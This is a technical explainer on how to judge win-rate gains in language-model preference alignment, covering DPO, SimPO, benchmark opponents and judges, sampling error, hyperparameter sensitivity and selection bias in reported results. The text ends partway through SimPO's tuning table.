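# Judging whether a win-rate gain in language-model preference alignment is robust: average and single-setting win rates

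## What a win rate measures in preference alignment

Preference alignment follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue text. Developers adjust the model so that people like its answers better, using comparisons in which someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for learning from such comparisons, and they usually report the benefit as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to that of a specified opponent. A typical paper claims that a new method raises the win rate a few percentage points above an older method's. Whether that gain is meaningful depends on how the researchers trained both models and how they measured the win rate.

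### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the classic procedure into three steps. First, developers train the pretrained model on example answers so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model usually serves as the reference model, the starting point for preference training. Next, they collect preference data (a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner) and use it to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Last, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well.

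Most researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model to get from comparisons to scores. It sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The third step has a standard objective:

maximize: average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

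The average runs over prompts and over answers that the model in training writes. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the reference model's probability, the divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives.

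The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable far outside that range. It also stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring replies. The hyperparameter β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Other methods use β for related quantities on different scales, so a value of 0.1 in one method is not necessarily equivalent to 0.1 in another.

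Since the objective averages over the model's own answers, reinforcement learning has to generate answers throughout training. REINFORCE, the simplest of the common algorithms, samples an answer, scores it, subtracts a baseline, and makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to the result. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network to predict the expected reward, which serves as the baseline, and clips each update to limit how far one batch can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the second network by sampling several answers to the same prompt and using their mean score as the baseline. It usually then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

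### Training on the pairs directly

All that sampling is slow and hard to tune. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. The objective above has a known exact solution: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solve that for the reward and it becomes β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each human choice in terms of the language model alone, and one can fit it to the data like any classifier. This is the DPO loss:

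loss = − average of log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Here y⁺ is the answer that won the comparison, y⁻ is the answer that lost, and the average runs over a fixed dataset of such pairs. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely the answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The loss falls when this logarithm increases for y⁺ relative to y⁻.

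Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. With β = 1, the formula then implies that the winner should win 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same change implies only 53%, and reaching 80% would require the winner's probability to grow by a factor of about a million relative to the loser's. That factor is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its words. A small β therefore lets the model move far from the reference before the loss becomes small, much as a small β does in reinforcement learning.

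DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, which explains much of its appeal and the many variants that change one term or another of its loss. But the loss depends only on answers already in the dataset, so it doesn't measure what else the model has become more likely to write.

### The opponent and the judge

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as 100 times the average, over prompts, of the judge's score for the evaluated model's answer against the opponent's. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It can also be a probability, if the judge is a language model that reports the strength of its preference. A model compared with itself should get 50%, and swapping the two models should turn a win rate of w into 100 − w.

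The second property holds if researchers count each tie as half a win or leave ties out, but it fails if they count a tie as a failure to win, because the tie then adds to neither side's win rate. If a model wins on 90 of 200 prompts, loses on 70 and ties on 40, its win rate is 55% with ties counted as half wins, 56.3% with ties left out, and 45% with ties counted as failures to win. When a paper does not state its rule, the win rate it reports could differ by more than most of the gains in dispute, depending on which rule it used.

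The choice of opponent matters far more. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark whose opponent is a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023, Dubois and colleagues report win rates of 15.8% for an older GPT-4 from June 2023 and 2.6% for Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Suppose the older GPT-4 is the reference model and preference training improves it. If the improved model beats the reference 55% of the time, and if the Bradley–Terry model holds for whole benchmarks (which it does only roughly), its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo should rise from 15.8% to about 19%. To reach 55% against GPT-4 Turbo, it would have to beat the reference about 87% of the time. A 55% win rate can therefore mean a slight improvement on the starting point or a very large one, depending on the opponent.

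A win rate also depends on the judge, which may be a person, a language model or a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from a DPO model and a PPO model under two different instructions. When asked only which summary better covered the important information, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time. When also asked which was more concise, it preferred DPO's 54% of the time. Human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The models were the same throughout, but DPO lost under the first wording and won under the second. GPT-4's individual verdicts matched the humans' 70% of the time under the first wording and 67% under the second, while humans agreed with one another 65% of the time, so neither wording was obviously flawed.

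Three tests recur in this literature.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions typical of what users typed into an early chatbot demo. GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. Many papers also quote the benchmark's length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both models' answers were equally long. The benchmark remains in use, and Wizwand's *Instruction Following Evaluation on AlpacaEval 2.0 (test)*, a page on a site that aggregates benchmark results, lists entries up to February 2026, including GRPO. However, Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, an entry in a software project tracker, classes the code as stale.

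*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 queries on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models. The opponent is a GPT-4 model from March 2023. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo grades each pair of answers twice, once in each order, on a five-point scale. LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer* records the release of version 2.0. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists results up to January 2026, with OpenAI's o3-mini at exactly 50, the score an opponent would have.

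Reddit TL;DR is a dataset for testing how well a model summarizes forum posts. Rafailov and colleagues compared the model's summaries with human-written summaries of the same posts. The dataset doesn't come with a standard judge or prompt wording, so each research team has to choose its own.

An Arena-Hard score is therefore hard to interpret without a version number, because changing the opponent changes every score. AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, has kept the same opponent from 2023. Models have improved since then, so beating that opponent is no longer evidence that a model is among the best.

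### How much of a gain is luck

A benchmark is a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a different win rate. If each prompt yields either a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1−p)/n). The measured win rate falls within two standard errors of the win rate over unlimited similar prompts about 95% of the time.

| Prompts | Standard error at p = 50% | 95% range around a measured 55% |
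|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 48.1% to 61.9% |
| 500 (Arena-Hard, first version) | 2.2 points | 50.6% to 59.4% |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 1.8 points | 51.6% to 58.4% |

A win rate of 55% on 200 prompts is therefore compatible with no improvement. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty when the judge gives graded scores, because those vary less than wins and losses. It would understate the uncertainty if someone counted Arena-Hard's two judgments per prompt as 1,000 independent observations, because the second judgment compares the same two answers and adds little new information.

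Li and colleagues instead use a bootstrap, which redraws the judgments at random many times, recomputes the score each time and measures the spread. They used it to check how often a benchmark can separate two models, meaning that the models' 95% intervals do not overlap. Across 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, and MT-Bench, an older test with 160 prompts, only 22.6%. Those models came from different companies and differed widely in ability. Two copies of one model that differ only in the preference algorithm will usually be much closer in ability, so benchmarks are likely to separate them less often than these figures suggest. Neither the bootstrap nor the formula covers the random variation from training, where a different seed produces a different model.

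Suppose a paper reports win rates of 55% for a new method and 52% for an old one, both against the same opponent on the same 805 prompts. The two win rates are correlated because some prompts suit the opponent and both models lose on them, while others are easy wins for both. Only the prompts on which the results differ help show which method is better. If the new model alone wins on a share b of the n prompts and the old model alone wins on a share c, the difference in win rates is b − c and its standard error is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n). Treating the win rates as independent instead gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which makes the 3-point difference look like noise.

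Suppose the new model alone wins on 11.5% of prompts and the old one alone on 8.5%. The difference is still 3 points, but the standard error drops to 1.6 points. If the shares are 6.5% and 3.5%, the standard error drops to 1.1 points, and the gain is fairly convincing if we consider only the error from prompt sampling. Each model's headline win rate is the same in all these cases, so a reader who has only those figures cannot do the paired calculation. This is a good reason for researchers to publish the result for each prompt.

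Gains can also be reported in percentage points or in relative terms. A rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of 4 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. Percentage points are the safer unit because the change is the same size for both models. The opponent's win rate falls from 60% to 56%, which is also 4 points but a relative loss of 6.7%. Relative gains look most impressive when the starting win rate is low. For example, a rise from 5% to 8% is a 60% relative improvement, but the model still loses 92% of comparisons.

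### Why win rate and not the training loss

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that the win rate, despite the many choices built into it, is the only sound basis for evaluation in preference learning. Preference data consists of prompts, answers from two competing models and a label for the winner, and they set two requirements for any score that respects such data. First, for a single prompt with one answer from each model, the score should rise with the probability that the evaluated model's answer beats its opponent's. Second, each comparison should count in proportion to how often it would arise, given the prompts of interest and the answers the two models actually produce. They prove that the only scores meeting both requirements are the win rate and versions of it that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability.

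Familiar alternatives to win rate fail one demand or the other. Ranking accuracy, the share of stored pairs that a model puts in the right order, does not measure whether the model would ever write either answer. Average reward meets both demands, as a transformed win rate, but only where the Bradley–Terry model is true.

The proof seems sound, though it establishes less than the paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate", might suggest. It concerns what preference data alone can support, and a developer who can also check whether an answer is correct has other evidence to use. The user must still choose the prompts, the opponent and the judge's environment. Zhang and Ranganath show that under Bradley–Terry the best possible model is best against every opponent. Where that assumption fails, the ranking of two models can depend on which opponent they are compared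 with. The theorem therefore supports measuring win rates, but it doesn't show that a particular win rate can be trusted.

Their second result concerns DPO. A lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, even with unlimited data and fresh answers sampled from the model. They give a small example with one prompt and three possible answers. Answer A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C about 93% of the time. The reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. Now compare two trained models, with β set to 1:

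| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Model 2 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | just over 70% | 0.86 |

Model 1 has the lower DPO loss, but Model 2 wins more often and has stayed slightly closer to the reference, so Model 2 is better on both parts of the original objective. The rankings differ because the DPO loss rewards accurate prediction of each comparison. Model 2 has nearly stopped writing C. Under the DPO formula, this implies that B beats C 97% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. The loss penalizes that overconfidence, even though a user would want the model to avoid the worst answer.

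The margin in this example is tiny, and the best DPO model is still the same as the best model under the reinforcement-learning objective. The problem arises before training reaches that optimum, and every real training run stops before then. Researchers should therefore decide when to stop a DPO run by measuring win rates rather than watching the loss.

Reinforcement learning optimizes something much closer to the win rate, but Zhang and Ranganath found that this did not make it dependable. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two public dialogue datasets. The same judge model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, which removes the usual mismatch between the preferences in the data and those of the evaluator. Lowering β weakens the penalty and should raise the win rate steadily. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, however, PPO with the standard objective beat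 its starting model 54.6% of the time at β = 1, 69.4% at 0.1, 63.9% at 0.01 and 70.5% at 0.001. The dip at 0.01 is several times the reported uncertainty of about one point. They attribute such irregularities to how well the optimization happened to go, which predicted win rates across their runs better than β or the form of the objective did, and they recommend training with several seeds. Testing only β = 0.01 would have put the method's win rate at 64%, compared with 70% at 0.001.

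## How an average win rate differs from a single-setting win rate

Zhang and Ranganath's PPO win rates of 64% and 70% are both correct, so anyone reporting such results has to choose between them. The 70% is the highest win rate PPO achieved at any single value of β. The 64% is the mean over all the values of β, which is the win rate to expect from one of those values picked at random.

A single-setting win rate is measured in one setting, which is one full combination of starting model, training data, task, hyperparameter values and sampling temperature (the number that controls how randomly the model chooses words). The hyperparameter values alone, such as a learning rate and a β, are called a configuration. An average win rate is the mean over several settings, whereas the highest win rate among them is a single-setting win rate. Even a single-setting win rate averages over prompts, so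 a reader has to check what else the researchers averaged over.

| Averaged over | Question the average answers |
|---|---|
| Prompts | How often does this one trained model win on requests of this kind? |
| Tasks | How well does the method do across a particular mix of uses, such as chat and summarizing? |
| Starting models | Does the method help people who begin from a different model? |
| Configurations | What should someone expect who does little or no tuning? |
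| Sampling temperatures | Does the gain depend on how randomly the model picks its words? |
| Seeds | What would another training run of the same recipe give? |

Training is expensive, so researchers can rarely average over all six. If they fix the ones they don't average over in advance, the win rate is fair but may not carry over to other settings. If they choose them after seeing the results, the win rate is probably too high even for the setting they chose.

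### Four summaries of the same results

Suppose researchers compare a new method with an old one on three tasks. They try four configurations of each method, train a separate model for each configuration and task, and measure each model's win rate against a fixed opponent. The numbers below are invented. The letters are only row labels, so configuration A of the new method is unrelated to configuration A of the old one.

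| Configuration | New: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | mean | Old: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 48 | 47 | 52.3 | 56 | 53 | 52 | 53.7 |
| B | 55 | 54 | 49 | 52.7 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 53.7 |
| C | 50 | 51 | 56 | 52.3 | 54 | 52 | 53 | 53.0 |
| D | 44 | 46 | 45 | 45.0 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51.3 |

There are at least four reasonable ways to boil this down to one number per method:

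| Summary | New | Old | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (best single result) | 62 | 56 | +6 |
| Per-task tuning, then the mean over tasks | 57.3 | 54.3 | +3.0 |
| Best shared configuration | 52.7 | 53.7 | −1.0 |
| Mean of all twelve results | 50.6 | 52.9 | −2.3 |

Per-task tuning picks the best configuration for each task separately, so the new method scores 62 with configuration A, 54 with B and 56 with C. The best shared configuration is the one with the highest mean across tasks, which is B for the new method and either A or B for the old one.

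The new method is 6 points ahead in its best setting but 2.3 points behind on average. An abstract could truthfully claim a gain of "up to 6 points", and the paper introducing SimPO, a variant of DPO, also uses "up to" in its headline claim. A rival could just as truthfully report the average deficit.

### Choosing before averaging

Per-task tuning and the best shared configuration use the same two operations in a different order. Per-task tuning chooses the best configuration and then averages over tasks. The shared configuration requires averaging over tasks first and then choosing. If w(t, c) is the win rate on task t with configuration c, then

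average over t of [ max over c of w(t, c) ] ≥ max over c of [ average over t of w(t, c) ]

Per-task tuning could have picked the best shared configuration for any task, so it scores at least as high as that configuration on every task and therefore also on average. The two averages are equal only when a single configuration is best, or tied for best, on all the tasks. The same argument applies whenever someone chooses separately within each group and then averages over groups, for example by picking a different training checkpoint for each benchmark.

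Choosing the best configuration for each task before averaging therefore never lowers a method's score, but it helps some methods much more than others. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) defines an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity as its mean score with tuning on each task minus the score of its best fixed configuration. In the invented example, sensitivity is 4.7 points for the new method and 0.7 for the old. The new method scores 3.0 points higher than the old when both are tuned on each task, but its sensitivity is 4.0 points higher, so it scores 1.0 point lower when each method uses one configuration for every task.

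Adkins and colleagues developed the measure for reinforcement learning outside language models. They trained PPO to control five simulated robots, running each of 625 configurations 200 times on each robot. Raw scores on different robots are not comparable, so they rescaled each robot's scores, setting the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1. They then added various forms of normalization, which practitioners often use in the hope of making PPO easier to tune.

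Three of the variants rescale the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than the algorithm predicted. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. The common variant, which subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, raised the score by more than the sensitivity, so its best shared configuration also beat plain PPO's. The two variants that divide by a range between percentiles raised the sensitivity by more than the score, so their best shared configurations did worse than plain PPO's, even though both variants beat plain PPO after tuning on each robot. Those two would have looked like improvements in a paper that reported only tuned scores.

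Simulated robots differ greatly from chat models, so these experiments support the usefulness of the measure more than they support any prediction about DPO or GRPO. The measure also depends on the choice of tasks, as Adkins and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a fourth task on which every configuration scores the same would lower the new method's sensitivity in the example from 4.7 points to 3.5, although the method hasn't changed. Two methods with equal sensitivity can also differ in how much tuning they need, because one may need a single hyperparameter adjusted for each task and the other a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how many hyperparameters need tuning on each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

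### How much of the best result is luck

So far the calculation has treated every win rate as exact. But each one includes some error, and the highest tends to be one whose error was favourable. This upward error is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it also invalidates the usual confidence interval around the winner's score.

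The size of the bias is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose K configurations are all equally good, with a true win rate p. Each measured win rate is p plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error s. The best measured win rate is then p plus the largest of K errors. The probability that all K errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)^K, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and its mean is

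m = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. This comes to 0.56 for two configurations, 1.16 for five and 1.95 for 24. The expected bias is m × s. With 805 prompts, as on AlpacaEval 2, s is about 1.8 points (1.76 before rounding). The best of five then looks about 2 points too good, and the best of 24 about 3.4 points too good. A researcher who tried 24 equally good versions of a method would on average report a gain of 3.4 points over any one of them.

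The bias rises quickly at first and then slowly. Going from one configuration to five adds 2 points, but going from 24 to 100 adds only one point. A modest search is therefore enough to produce a gain as large as many papers report. If the new method was tried with 24 configurations and the old method with five, about 1.4 points of the difference between them would be bias.

Picking the configuration with the highest measured win rate overstates its true win rate most when all the configurations are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, because the option chosen is then more often the one that is truly best. The simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomized experiments, likewise showed the largest bias with small samples, noisy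 measurements and near-ties. Near-ties are common in hyperparameter searches, especially once researchers have narrowed the range to values that work.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried this out on Chatbot Arena. The site had let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only one, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To see what chance alone could do, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. On the usual scale for such ratings, 17 points means that one copy should beat the other 52.4% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The uncertainty was about 20 points in each direction, so the gap is entirely ordinary. But a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without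 improving anything. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site.)

### Why the bias is usually smaller

The figures of 2 and 3.4 points assume independent errors, but researchers normally test all their configurations on the same prompts, so the errors are correlated. An error that raises every configuration's score equally doesn't change which one scores highest, so only the part of the error that differs between configurations contributes to the bias. If the errors of every pair of configurations have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

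A reader can estimate this factor from how often two configurations get different results on the same prompt. For equally good configurations with win rates near 50%, 1 − ρ is twice the share of prompts on which one wins and the other loses.

| Configurations tried | Bias with independent errors | Results differ on 20% of prompts | Results differ on 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
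| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

All figures are in percentage points, for 805 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the correlation between models' scores along with the difference between those scores, which would let readers make this adjustment themselves.

Other fields provide good evidence that the shrinkage is real. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the same arithmetic, this much similarity would cut the bias by a little over a third. The paper also found high similarity among models from a large hyperparameter search, and it cites studies in which new test sets showed little or no overfitting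 after years of reusing the old ones.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the bias directly in an audit of their own software. The software, which picks a prediction model for a table of data, tried many candidates on each dataset, scored them all on the test data and reported the best. On the datasets where they could trace the search, this overstated accuracy by up to 0.27 points on average, while a formula that treats the errors as independent gives 1.30 points. Shared test data explains only part of the gap, because their formula, s × √(2 ln K), is an upper bound that exceeds the exact value by about a quarter at 40 candidates, and because they measured the bias relative to a candidate that was already well chosen.

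The small bias still affected the win rate. When Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches on 104 datasets both ways, choosing on the test data raised the share of datasets on which their software beat two rivals from 32.7% to 37.5%. Many of the contests were close enough for a fraction of a point of accuracy to change the winner. Their corrected run was still in progress when they posted the preprint, so these figures may change. Their largest error was a separate one. The software had been overrunning its time limit, and the extra computing time accounted for most of its original lead.

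Comparing configurations on the same prompts removes only the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. Each configuration also has its own noise from training and from sampling answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to sampled answers. Averaging over several answers to each question reduces the sampling noise, and doing this while comparing models on the same questions can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. Reducing the noise from training requires training the model again.

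Noise also makes methods look more sensitive than they are. Per-task tuning picks the highest measured win rate on each task, which favors lucky errors. Choosing one shared configuration by its average over three tasks reduces this effect, because averaging shrinks independent errors by a factor of √3. With four equally good configurations and a standard error of 1.8 points, per-task tuning would overstate the win rate by 1.8 points and the best shared configuration would overstate it by 1.0, so a method with no sensitivity would appear to have 0.8 points. The old method's 0.7 points is therefore no evidence of sensitivity, while the new method's 4.7 points is far too large for noise to explain.

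Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the configuration on one set of prompts and reporting the win rate on another. The errors on the new prompts had no influence on the choice, so they are as likely to be negative as positive. However, splitting a set of prompts makes the reported win rate less precise. If researchers split 805 prompts in half, its standard error rises from 1.8 points to 2.5.

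Testing on new prompts does not settle whether the method is better, because the chosen training run may have gone unusually well. The resulting model would then really be better and would score well on new prompts too, but a second run with the same configuration would probably score lower. A claim about the method therefore needs new training seeds as well. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a two-stage procedure in which researchers search with a few runs per configuration, then rerun the best-scoring configuration many times with new seeds. The reruns give an unbiased score for that configuration, but this score tends to understate the best the method can do, because the search may have missed the best configuration.

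When new data is unavailable, statistical corrections can be used, including one that Zrnic and Fithian propose. They need to be used carefully, because some aggressive corrections made the winner look worse than it was in the simulations in *Valuing Winners*. When one option was clearly ahead, the uncorrected figure was often more accurate.

### When each summary is the right one

The peak win rate is the natural figure for a new idea. A method that does badly even after extensive tuning may be flawed, and if it does well, someone may later find a way to tune it with less compute. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* accepts results with near-optimal hyperparameters for roughly these reasons, but warns that they can simply reflect a larger search. The peak is also the figure that matters to a company that plans to train one model for one purpose and has the budget for dozens of runs.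 The company won't use bad hyperparameters, so it doesn't care how the method performs with them, but it should still want the win rate on new prompts.

The same defence applies to per-task tuning if users will train a separate model for each task. They would if the tasks were, say, summarizing forum posts and answering medical questions for different customers, but not if the three tasks are benchmarks for one chat assistant. The new method's 57.3 combines results from configurations A, B and C, but a developer who needs one configuration for all three tasks would get at most 52.7.

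A shared configuration can expose failures that tuning on each problem hides. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compared four algorithms on six small control problems. A neural-network algorithm called DeepQ looked reliable when tuned on each problem. With one configuration for all six, it did worse than acting at random on two of them, because the configuration with the best mean performance across the six performed poorly on those two. The four algorithms ranked the same either way.

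A shared configuration also takes fewer runs to identify, since the results from all the tasks help to choose it. Tuning each problem separately is error-prone. Patterson and colleagues used 250 runs of every configuration to establish the correct order of the algorithms on each problem, and then simulated 10,000 papers with far fewer runs. With three runs per configuration, the order was wrong in 7% to 54% of the simulated papers, depending on the problem. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% of them on the problem where the algorithms were hardest to rank.

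A shared configuration may be too strict a test, because most practitioners would at least adjust the learning rate for a new dataset. It may also be too lenient, because researchers choose the best shared configuration after seeing results on all the tasks, whereas someone with a new task has to rely on what worked elsewhere. Leaving out one task at a time imitates that situation in the example. The configuration is chosen using the other two tasks, and its win rate is recorded on the one left out. The new method then scores 50, 48 and 47, a mean of 48.3, and the old method scores 55, 53 and 52, a mean of 53.3. The new method's deficit grows from 1 point to 5. This is probably the most realistic figure for people who apply a published configuration to their own data.

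The mean of all twelve results is the result to expect from picking a configuration at random. Its main advantage is that it avoids selection bias, but it depends on which configurations researchers include. Without configuration D, which is the worst for both methods, the new method's deficit falls from 2.3 points to 1.0. Researchers could also make a rival method look fragile by including hyperparameter values that nobody would use. An intermediate option is to report the expected best result for a given search budget. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) studies how to estimate this quantity.

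### Which tasks, and with what weight

Configurations A and C of the new method have the same mean win rate, 52.3%. With C, the new method wins at least 50% of the time on every task. With A, it wins easily on task 1 but loses to the opponent on the other two. For someone who mainly cares about task 3, A is 9 points worse than C, which the mean doesn't show. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) raises the same concern about language benchmarks, where a system can have the highest average even if it beats its rivals only on a few outlying tasks.

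The mean also depends on which tasks the researchers include. In the example, the old method leads by 1 point with the best shared configuration. Removing any one of the three tasks and choosing the best shared configurations again puts the new method ahead by half a point. With fewer tasks, a shared configuration can suit each one better, so the new method's sensitivity lowers its mean less. Adding a fourth task that closely resembles task 1 also puts the new method ahead by half a point, because its best result now counts twice. The 1-point deficit is therefore weak evidence against the new method, while its much greater sensitivity is a firmer finding.

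If researchers drop tasks after seeing the results, they reintroduce selection bias through the choice of tasks. Near-duplicate tasks can enter a benchmark by accident. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes an image benchmark in which several tasks use the same input data, which gives those images extra weight. It also notes that a plain mean favours tasks with more room for improvement. The new method's win rates range over 18 points on task 1 and only 8 on task 2, so task 1 has more influence on which configuration comes out best, even though each counts for a third of the average.

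Other formulas weight scores differently. A harmonic mean, for instance, penalizes very low scores heavily. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that, in a benchmark of 498 programming tasks scored with a harmonic mean, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each system's score. That may be sensible if rare, severe failures matter more than typical performance, but a reader would not guess it from the final score.

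The choice of weights doesn't always matter. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) ranked image models by their plain mean over tasks, by several weighted means and by the geometric mean, and the rankings had correlations above 0.95. This is reassuring for a broad ranking, but less so for a comparison between two preference methods, because two methods with close scores can swap places while the overall ranking barely changes.

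MLPerf Inference, a benchmark for the speed of machine-learning systems, has no summary score. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) explains that tasks matter differently to different users and that weighting them is "highly subjective". Preference researchers could similarly publish the win rate for every task and configuration, as in the twelve results per method above, so that readers can apply the weights that suit their own use.

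## SimPO: four model settings and one headline figure

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a variant of DPO and reported its win rates on four starting models. The abstract gives only the largest gains over DPO, "up to" 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, but readers can calculate the average gain from the full published table.

### The loss

DPO's loss depends on how far the probability of each answer has moved from the reference model's, but the trained model generates answers without using the reference model. Meng and colleagues looked at training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by the DPO formula. In almost half of them, the model still gave the losing answer the higher average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

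SimPO trains on that average directly:

loss = − average of log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in answer y, and the other symbols except γ mean the same as in DPO. The division by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Training on totals would force the model to inflate the probability of long answers whenever the winner was longer. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, SimPO did worse than DPO in both settings where they tried it. The loss also needs no reference model, which cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% in their test.

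The new hyperparameter γ is a target margin. The ratio γ/β sets the gap that training aims for between the winner's average log-probability and the loser's. One of the paper's models used β = 2 and γ = 1.6, which gives a target gap of 0.8. At that gap, the expression inside σ is zero, the loss is log 2, and a typical token of the winner is about 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the loser. Training pushes the two answers apart strongly below that gap and more weakly above it.

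SimPO's β is on a different scale from DPO's because it multiplies an average over tokens instead of a total. In a 300-token answer, β = 2 gives each token a weight of 2/300, or about 0.007, slightly below the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that researchers commonly try for DPO. Using DPO's β = 0.1 in SimPO would shrink the preference signal twentyfold compared with β = 2, and SimPO does badly at that value in the comparison of twenty DPO variants discussed later.

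SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate and varied training data, and they concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

### Four settings, each tuned separately

The four starting models come from two families, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). For the two "Base" settings, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on a public set of dialogues, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the two "Instruct" settings, they started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta had released. Each chat model generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, a small ranking model called PairRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the training pair.

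They tried four learning rates, two values of β and six of γ, and ended up with a different configuration for each starting model:

| Setting | Learning rate | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 0.0000003 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.0000005 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.0000006 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |

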